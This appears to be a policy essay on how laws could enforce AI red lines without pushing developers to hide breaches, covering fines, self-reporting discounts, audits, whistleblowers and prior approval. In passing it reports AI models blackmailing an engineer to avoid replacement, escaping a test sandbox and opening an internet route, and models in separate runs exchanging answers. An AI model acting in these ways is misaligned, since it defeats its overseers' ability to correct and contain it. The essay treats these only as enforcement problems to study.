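Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model and what they found. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that, in a fictional workplace, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In April 2026 a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos, another Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off test system and report back. KQED reported that the model did so and then built a route to the wider internet.

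In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the level OpenAI calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

That announcement is both a warning and an advertisement. A bank that wants to find holes in its own defences would like to buy such a model, and an investor would like to own part of the company that sells it. The company therefore gains more from this publicity than from disclosing an escape, which mainly shows that its controls are weak.

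Whether a capability report is evidence of a breach depends on how lawmakers write the red line. If they ban attacks, a model that could carry one out has not crossed the line, although an authority could use the report to decide which model to watch. If they ban the capability itself, a developer that reports it in a system card is admitting a breach. Researchers obtained many of these results by deliberately provoking the model in a test, so a rule that counted test results as breaches would most heavily penalize the companies that test most thoroughly.

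Some disclosure is compulsory. Anthropic has filed a registration statement, the document an American company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if the statement leaves out a material risk. In the November version, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

### The suit of 12 November 2026

Two days after Anthropic filed that version, four nonprofits quoted it in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to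 Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Much of their case comes from the defendants' own leaders:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go very badly at about 25 percent.
- Elon Musk of SpaceX compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".
- Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

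The plaintiffs combine these warnings with recent incidents. They begin with the July escape and also cite a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

On 13 November, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling by early December. The quotations may persuade the public more than the judge, because a warning that a technology might be dangerous does not prove that selling it is unlawful.

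Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive if the plaintiffs ask for a severe remedy. Suppose a company would lose $100 billion if a court froze its development, and its lawyers put the chance of that at 1 percent. The expected loss is then $1 billion, a thousand times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. The loss and the probability are invented, but they show why company lawyers might worry more about an injunction than about a regulator.

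It is less clear that the suit punishes candour in particular. By July neither Google DeepMind nor xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had reported a containment failure, but the plaintiffs sued Google and SpaceX's AI business anyway. Keeping quiet about incidents did not prevent a lawsuit, although it may have left the plaintiffs with less evidence. Many of the quotations are also years old, and the companies cannot take them back, so the suit can only affect what they say next.

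A company that talks publicly about slowing down can be sued for that as well as for being dangerous. In September, customers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### What existing laws charge for a breach and for a lie

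Regulators' penalties depend on what the law forbids. The table gives the maximum fines in the three most relevant laws. In the European Union, the maximum is the higher of the two figures, except for small companies, for which Article 99 sets it at the lower one. Turnover means a company's worldwide annual sales.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | A prohibited practice, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
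| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Misleading an authority that has asked for information | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, or misleading the Commission about them | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Failing to report or publish, making false statements, or breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
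| New York, RAISE Act | Failing to report, or making false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The gap between 7 percent and 1 percent matters when an authority asks a guilty company what it has done. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of €700 million if it admits a prohibited practice. If it lies and is not caught, it pays nothing. If it is caught, it risks the same €700 million plus another €100 million for the lie.

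If authorities always imposed the maximum, lying would be cheaper unless the chance of exposure was above 87.5 percent. Raising the fine for misleading an authority to 7 percent as well would lower that threshold to 50 percent. This fine applies only to replies to a request, so a company that nobody has questioned can stay silent without risking it.

A company that reports itself may pay less, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether the company notified them of the breach and how far it cooperated. But the Act does not fix the size of the reduction, so a company cannot work out in advance how much it would save by confessing. If the company in the example could count on a 40 percent discount, admitting the breach would cost €420 million, and lying would be cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure was below 52.5 percent.

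Most of this does not yet apply to the incidents at OpenAI. The Act's list of prohibited practices covers social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation and biometric surveillance, but not hacking or escape from a sandbox. Frontier developers mainly face Article 101, under which the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The maximum fine for misleading the Commission is the same as for breaking the rules. If the Commission could fine a company separately for each, lying would lower the company's expected fine only when the chance of exposure was below one half. However, Article 101 does not require the Commission to consider whether a company reported its own violation when setting a fine.

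California's law covers behaviour much like the proposed red lines, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). But it fines companies for failing to report a critical safety incident, not for the model's behaviour itself. According to a summary in the National Law Review, companies must report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In principle, a company can therefore avoid a fine by reporting an incident, whereas critics of harsh penalties worry about giving companies a reason to conceal one.

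In practice, the duty to report covers very few incidents. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED noted that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports to the emergency office are not public. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is also trivial compared with the cost of the delays OpenAI described.

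New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states' laws focus on transparency and incident reporting.

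### Why developers resemble the profit-seeker

Frontier developers mostly resemble one of the economic model's two types of violator, the company that profits in private. OpenAI did not want its models to escape, but it saved time and computing power by running them with weaker controls, and it would have kept those savings if nobody had heard of the escape. Many security experts told Axios that basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents, which suggests the savings were real.

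The model therefore predicts that a developer will announce its breaches while the penalty is small and stop announcing them as the penalty grows. Suppose a red-line law fined a developer €700 million for an escape, and outsiders would discover half of all escapes that developers didn't announce. Announcing one would add €350 million to the expected fine. For the developer to benefit from announcing, a reputation for candour would have to be worth more than that, and few companies could be sure it was.

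Capability reports are a mixed case. A developer needs customers to know what its model can do, but it can advertise a model that is good at finding software bugs without adding that the model has reached a critical level of danger, so a heavy penalty could lead it to drop the warning and keep the advertisement. Executives who predict disaster are closer to the fame-seeking scientist, because a warning that nobody hears gains them nothing. If they were penalized for giving warnings, they would stop, and since a warning is not a breach, the public would lose information without becoming any safer.

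Such a fine could also discourage a company from looking for breaches. OpenAI acknowledged that before July it had not applied its monitoring to every training run that used tools. It has since expanded the monitoring, which will probably give it more incidents to report.

### Whether legal risk has already changed what companies publish

Evidence of the new laws' effects is thin so far, and the clearest effect is that companies publish more documents. OpenAI wrote a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations in California and under the EU's code of practice. It kept this separate from its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The separation may limit what a prosecutor can enforce, because California's SB 53 allows fines for a developer that breaks its own safety framework. But OpenAI did not give that as its reason, and a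 regulator might find the separate document easier to use.

A published promise can become a liability. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and it clarified the framework's wording in the model's safety report. Fortune (2026) reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Disputes like this give a company's lawyers a reason to write vaguer promises.

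The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development as they approached certain red lines, according to KQED. Fear of fines could have contributed, but so could competition, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to those that carry on. The finding doesn't show how much either contributed.

According to a summary by techyes (2025), Wired's sources said in late 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harms of AI, and at least two employees reportedly left as a result. One of them complained of pressure to act as an advocacy arm for the company. That is a commercial or political motive, and it shows that a company can hold back unwelcome findings without any threat from a court.

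There is also some evidence against a chilling effect. OpenAI announced its second pause about a week after news of the antitrust suit, and published *Managing frontier AI risk*, with a section on disclosing incidents, six days after the nonprofits sued. But a company prepares such documents well in advance, and lawyers may need months to change what it is willing to say.

A change in disclosure would probably show first in who reports incidents. Hugging Face revealed the July attack before OpenAI did, Transluce raised the possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange, and OpenAI disclosed the six incidents in September. If victims and outside researchers began to uncover most incidents while companies reported fewer of their own, fear of liability would become a more plausible explanation, though better outside detection could explain part of the change.

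## Enforcing AI red lines without driving breaches into secrecy

A developer that reports an escape today pays almost nothing in fines. A red-line law with serious penalties would change that, and developers that resemble the profit-seeking company would then have good reason to stop reporting escapes. Lawmakers can reduce the penalty for breaches that violators report, increase it for breaches they conceal, find breaches without the violators' help, or require proof of safety before the work begins. The first two options both depend on a real chance of discovery, so neither works well alone.

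### A lower fine for violators who report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a risk-neutral violator will report if the fine for reporting is no higher than the expected penalty for keeping quiet. If the two are equal, violators pay the same on average, so the same people break the rule, but the authority no longer has to search for those who have confessed. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection, which makes the expected penalty $100. A reporting fine of $99 would then bring in confessions and barely weaken deterrence.

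Violators in this model cannot hide, but the company in the earlier illustration can. It gains 10 from a breach kept from the public. At a penalty of 20, its cheapest option without reporting is to hide the breach at an expected cost of 5, made up of 3 for concealment and 2 for the one-in-ten chance of paying the penalty. Suppose the law charges only 4.9 for a breach that a company reports to the authority in confidence. The company will report, because that leaves it with 5.1 instead of 5. The authority then learns of every such breach instead of a tenth of them, and nobody wastes 3 on a cover-up. Deterrence hardly suffers, because the only new offenders are companies that gain between 4.9 and 5 from a breach.

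With this discount, a legislature can raise the penalty for unreported breaches without driving violators to hide them. At a penalty of 50, hiding costs 3 + 5 = 8, so the fine for reported breaches can rise to just under 8. A heavy fine for admitted breaches leads violators to hide them, but a heavy penalty for concealed breaches encourages reporting.

But the discount has to be very large. A reporting fine of 4.9 is about 75 percent below a penalty of 20, and a fine of 7.9 is 84 percent below a penalty of 50. With a 25 percent reduction, like the one in the 2027 doping code, the company facing a penalty of 20 would pay 15 to confess what it could hide for 5. Kaplow and Shavell noticed the same problem in existing laws, which often give only a modest reduction even when punishment is far from certain.

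The discount should go only to violators who give up publicity, because without confidentiality it could fail to deter fame-seekers. The scientist in the earlier example gains 1 from the act in private and 9 from publicity, so a penalty of 20 stops her. If she could announce the act publicly and still face a penalty of only 4.9, she would come out 5.1 ahead and go through with it.

A discount may also encourage a company to look for breaches it does not know about, provided that the full penalty applies to those as well. At a penalty of 20, a company that has unknowingly crossed a red line, and so has not hidden it, expects to lose 6. Finding and reporting the breach would reduce that loss to 4.9, a saving of 1.1. But if there is only a one in ten chance that a breach exists, a search is worth just 0.11. That incentive is weak, so the law would probably have to require monitoring too.

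### Where the discount fails

All of this depends on violators fearing discovery. If the authority would never find those who stay silent, they have no reason to confess when confessing carries any fine at all. The law could pay violators to confess, but when the cartel experiment offered rewards for reporting, participants lured partners into cartels in order to report them.

Some AI breaches come close to this case. When models in OpenAI's supposedly separate training runs exchanged answers through an internal file store, there was no outside victim to complain. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, the victim knew about the breach and only the culprit's identity was in doubt. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a single confession ends the search in such cases. They also recommend reducing the sanction more for someone who confesses while the police have little evidence than for someone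 who waits until the police have a lot.

A company might confess to a minor offence to draw attention away from a serious one. In Kaplow and Shavell's version with several kinds of offence, the authority therefore still checks people who admit minor offences. It checks people who report nothing most often and exempts from checks only those who confess to the worst offences.

Some violators will stay silent even if the discount is the right size, because they underestimate the risk or do not realize that the rule covers them. The European Union's duty to report serious incidents already has this problem. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. Herbosch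 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If a company's lawyers believe it has no duty to report an incident, a discount will not persuade it to do so.

The more serious problem is that a discount reveals a breach without preventing it. In the example, the company still crosses the red line and pays 4.9, although a red line is supposed to mark acts that nobody may commit, however much they pay. If a model has copied itself onto computers around the world and nobody can recall it, confessing promptly and paying a fine does little to help.

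Discounts for self-reporting are more useful for events that come before the irreversible one. Kaplow and Shavell mention that early word of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, and so can early word of a model's escape. A law could offer the largest discount for reports made within the first hours and reduce it after that. It could also cover near misses, in which a safeguard failed but nothing worse followed.

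*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to reward developers for sharing near misses without using fines. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive what others contribute, and they would share commercially sensitive training details only with governments. The weakness is that the developer with the most advanced models, which may have the most to report, may also learn the least from other developers' reports.

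### Lawsuits and safe harbours

A regulator can lower its own fine for companies that report a breach, but not their losses in private lawsuits. The nonprofits that sued five developers in November built much of their case from the companies' own statements, and a detailed confession would give the next plaintiff better evidence. If reporting added 3 to a company's expected losses from lawsuits, then at a penalty of 20 the reporting fine would have to fall below 2 to make confessing cheaper than hiding.

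A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from some legal consequences if they meet set conditions. The European Commission provides a small one by saying that reporting a serious incident does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a plaintiff can still learn what happened from a report that admits no fault.

A broader safe harbour would leave victims worse off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One compromise would make the report inadmissible in court but let victims sue on evidence they gathered themselves. Such a rule would hardly disadvantage Hugging Face, which had investigated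 the attack itself, but it would greatly disadvantage a victim who learned of the harm only from the report.

### Punishing the cover-up

A legislature can add a fine for concealment instead of reducing the penalty for confession. At a penalty of 20, hiding the breach leaves the company with 5 and staying silent leaves it with 4. Because the authority catches one hider in ten, an extra fine of more than 10 lowers the expected payoff from hiding by more than 1, which makes silence the better choice. The company still commits the breach, but routine inspections now have a 30 percent chance of finding it.

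After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 broadened the US definition of obstruction of justice, and in January 2003 the US Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for serious cases. Sanchirico doubted that harsher sanctions for obstruction would achieve much, since they give offenders a reason to cover up the obstruction too.

The illustration can include his objection. Suppose the company can spend another 0.5 to disguise its cover-up, so that investigators who uncover the breach notice the concealment only one time in five. If the extra fine is 15, ordinary hiding leaves the company with 3.5, silence with 4, and hiding with the disguise with 4.2, so the company buys the disguise. The legislature would have to raise the extra fine above 25, instead of 10, to make silence the better choice, and the company might then find a way to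 hide the disguise.

So the objection shows that punishing concealment has greater drawbacks and achieves less than it seems to, but not that it is useless. Concealment is also hard to prove. Appeal courts found fault with the jury instructions in two well-known convictions from the period: those of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for destroying audit documents, and the banker Frank Quattrone, who had urged subordinates to "clean up those files". If an AI company deleted its training logs every week, a prosecutor would have to show that it meant to destroy evidence rather than save on storage.

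Sanchirico preferred to make hiding less effective. He recommended investigative procedures that exploit the limits of human thinking and the fragility of agreements between conspirators. For example, inspectors might interview a laboratory's engineers separately and without notice. Each engineer hiding a breach would have to keep a false story straight and trust the others to do the same.

If such methods raised the chance of catching a hiding company from 10 to 20 percent, the company would no longer hide at a penalty of 20, since it would keep 3 by hiding and 4 by staying silent. It would also give up the breach at any penalty above 35, rather than only above 70. Unlike an extra fine, better detection doesn't give the company a second thing to conceal. The company could still try to outwit the inspectors, but each dollar it spent on hiding would remove less of the risk.

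Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, suggests a penalty that rises automatically as a violation gets harder to find. When the law punishes every kind of tax evasion alike, rational taxpayers choose the least conspicuous kind. Raskolnikov would add a penalty equal to a fraction of the legitimate deduction, credit or loss on the same line of the tax return. Suppose two taxpayers each claim a false deduction of $10,000. One has no genuine deductions on that line, and the other has $190,000 of them, which make the false one easy to miss. With an added penalty of 5 percent, the first pays nothing extra and the second pays another $9,500.

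A red-line law could copy this by tying part of the fine to the amount of lawful computing in the facility where the breach took place. A company that slipped a forbidden training run into a busy data centre would pay more than one that used an otherwise idle building. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent to conceal. But a large developer would pay more than a small one for an honest accident. A discount for prompt reporting would soften that, since a company that had not meant to hide the breach would have little reason to keep quiet once it knew.

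### Auditors and evaluators

Outside auditors can find breaches without a confession, but how much they find depends on what they can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to examine the inside of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. The audits would also cover systems that a company uses only internally, which is essential for red lines because several of OpenAI's incidents happened before any release.

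Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Current audits are therefore least reliable for the companies trying hardest to hide something.

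An audit can be useful even if it misses most deception. In the illustration, an authority that catches one hider in five instead of one in ten needs only half the penalty. An audit also catches careless companies that are not hiding anything. But its findings may go out of date within days or weeks as models and the software around them change, so Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring between the deeper reviews.

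Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may hesitate to offend the client. To limit this conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to audit the auditors.

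An evaluator who works inside the company full time is harder to mislead than one who visits. Amodei conceded in September that in Anthropic's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In November, he said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants a law to require them at every frontier company, with "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

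Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the idea but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo Research does this kind of testing and stands to gain from demand for it. Its warning is still sound, because an evaluator who is allowed to investigate but not to publish or alert a regulator adds little to the company's risk of exposure.

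Regulators can also question developers directly. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The fine for a misleading answer threatens only companies that the regulator has questioned, so the regulator could put the same questions to every developer each quarter.

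### Employees who report their employer

A secret that many employees share is hard to keep. If each of ten employees who know of a breach has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will report it is about 10 percent, and with fifty employees it is about 39 percent. These figures are a rough guide, because people who work together influence one another, as the long silence around He Jiankui suggests.

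Employees have strong reasons to stay quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report violations, but the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

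A red-line law would partly solve this problem even if it never mentioned whistleblowers, because dangerous conduct that is now legal would become a violation that employees could report under existing protections. Retaliation would still be hard to prove. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues with similar concerns might decide not to risk raising them.

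The wording of whistleblower protections also matters. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to California's frontier AI law narrowed who qualifies. Engineers who are unsure whether they qualify will probably keep quiet, and the engineers who run the experiments are the most likely to see a breach.

Legislators could also pay whistleblowers a share of the fine. A share of a €700 million fine could outweigh the loss of a career, which protection from dismissal alone cannot. But an employee could provoke a model into crossing a red line to collect the reward, or notice a fault and let it grow until it was worth reporting. The law could refuse payment to anyone who caused the breach or delayed reporting it, though delay would be hard to prove. A fixed payment would remove the reason to wait for a bigger fine.

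### Proof before training or release

All these measures apply after a breach. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* instead calls for proof of safety in advance, arguing that no penalty can deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control.

Raising a fine beyond what a company is worth adds no deterrence, because the company could not pay it. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which makes the expected damage $10 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so even certain bankruptcy after a disaster adds only $500 million to its expected costs. The company therefore has a financial reason to go ahead with any run that earns more than $500 million.

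Penalties can still deter companies from risking a disaster, because a legislature can punish the steps that come before one, such as training without containment or switching off a monitor. At that stage the company can afford the fine and a court still exists to impose it. A duty to seek approval also needs a penalty, or a company could ignore it.

If companies need prior approval to train or release a model, an authority only has to prove that a company went ahead without permission. It does not have to show what the model did or what the company knew. Failing to tell the authority about a model is then itself a violation. This is a large advantage over a reporting duty, under which a company can always say that it noticed nothing.

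The rule works only if developers and regulators can tell where the line is. The post on the OECD's site contrasts a ban on self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with a ban on seeking power, which might cover a harmless request for faster access to information. It recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The burden of proof would then move to the developer.

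According to the post, developers of current language models probably cannot meet that burden, because the models' inner workings are too opaque for precise guarantees. Testing a random sample of prompts is not enough, because attackers search for the few that defeat the safeguards. The post still defends the requirement by pointing to nuclear regulators, who require operators to prove an extremely low chance of failure before a plant starts up, whether or not anyone yet knows how to build such a plant. On this view, the required level of safety depends on what the public needs, even if the industry cannot yet achieve it.

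That is a good answer to a company that finds the standard inconvenient, but it does not deal with secrecy. As with embryo editing, an authority that never approves anything gives people no reason to apply rather than hide. Nuclear regulators can refuse applications with little risk of secret building, because a power station is nearly impossible to build in secret. The largest training runs are also hard to hide because they need enormous facilities, but smaller runs are easier to conceal. A regulator could keep developers applying by approving limited work under strict containment and allowing more as the evidence improved.

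Stanton reports that Amodei would let the government block internal training as well as commercial releases, after mandatory testing by public agencies or organizations they license. If the rule covered only releases, a company could still use its most dangerous system internally. Amodei also wants a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and a duty to disclose serious incidents.

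Critics suspect that such proposals serve the companies that make them. When Amodei argued in June that the government should have the power to block dangerous systems, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in Anthropic's lead. A leading developer can indeed afford testing more easily than a newcomer. Limiting the testing requirement to the most capable models would spare most newcomers, but it would still apply to one that was about to catch up.

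Officials may also abuse the power or use it carelessly. The policy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers have less reason to be frank in their applications if they can't tell what would win approval. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process, which would also help developers predict whether candour will count against them.

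### Why harsh penalties may be worth some secrecy

Even if none of these remedies worked, a harsh penalty could still do more good than harm. The cost of hiding makes some violators give up, and the illustration counts only the direct expense. A secret AI project would have other troubles:

- It could not tell recruits what they would be working on, and every recruit would be another possible witness.
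- Its engineers would have to work in separate groups that could not freely discuss their results, which slows research.
- It could not easily sell a product whose abilities gave the breach away, or raise money from investors who wanted to inspect the technology.

The last of these could matter most. Suppose half of the company's private gain of 10 comes from customers who insist on a clean audit, so a secret breach is worth only 5. Hiding would cost the company exactly 5 at a penalty of 20, so any higher penalty would make it obey. When it could sell freely, the penalty had to be above 70. Large customers, including governments, could therefore strengthen the law by refusing to buy from developers that have not passed an audit. The effect is much weaker for a company that uses the forbidden system only to speed up its own research, because no customer sees the system.

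Slowing a violator down is also useful in itself. If a secret project takes three years instead of one, that gives inspectors two more years to find it and other developers more time to build defences.

But each secret breach may be more dangerous than an open one. Staff who fear prosecution may switch off the logs that would show a model misbehaving, and a company that cannot ask for help may take longer to contain an escape. A harsher penalty that halved the number of breaches, as in the earlier example of fifty scientists and fifty companies, would still do harm on balance if each hidden breach were more than twice as dangerous as an open one. That is plausible for an accidental escape, where early help matters most, and it is the best reason to combine a harsh penalty with a large reduction for reporting.

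Some sanctions are useful even when they deter nobody, because they leave a dangerous party unable to do harm. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation. Prison is the usual example, but taking away a company's right to operate in some field has the same effect. A court could bar a developer from large training runs after a serious breach. The right sanction for incapacitation does not depend on how likely the authority was to catch the violator, so a violator's efforts to hide do not weaken the case for it.

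Polinsky and Shavell also explain why prison may be necessary for individuals when the employer can afford any fine. The worst a company can do to an employee is cut their pay or dismiss them, which may not deter someone who expects a fortune from a breakthrough. Personal liability gives engineers a strong reason to refuse an illegal order, but it also gives an engineer who has made a mistake a reason to hide it from the company. The law would therefore need to offer the discount to individuals as well as firms.

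Stigler's warning about uniform maximum penalties applies here too, so a legislature should not threaten a company with the same ruinous penalty for a brief, contained escape as for concealing a large one. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that under graded penalties, those for lesser acts may be too low to deter them. Spending more on detecting the gravest breaches eases this problem, since it raises the expected penalty for those breaches without lowering it for lesser ones.

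### When the violator is a state

Most of these remedies assume an authority that can punish the violator and offer it a lighter penalty, but governments rarely face one. Governments can also prosecute whistleblowers for revealing official secrets, and they would hardly let a rival's evaluators work in a military laboratory.

Self-reporting may still be possible when both sides fear the same accident. Amodei praised the White House for steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A government could use a private line to warn its rival about an escaped model while avoiding public humiliation, the main penalty it would otherwise face. It would be much less likely to admit a deliberate breach.

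The threat of losing trade can take the place of a fine. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States stop trying to hold back Chinese AI development if China agrees to jointly pace frontier development. The United States could then threaten to restore its chip restrictions if it caught China cheating. The threat would be stronger if chips were delivered in yearly instalments, because China would keep any that had already arrived. Amodei, by contrast, wants strong export controls alongside domestic regulation. Those controls may slow a Chinese breach, but threatening to withhold chips won't deter a country that already can't buy them.

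A government may also order a company to cross a red line, for example by building a mass surveillance system. The company would have little to fear from domestic law, and an auditor licensed by that government would report the breach to the people who ordered it. Only someone outside the country, or a court willing to rule against its own government, could punish the breach.
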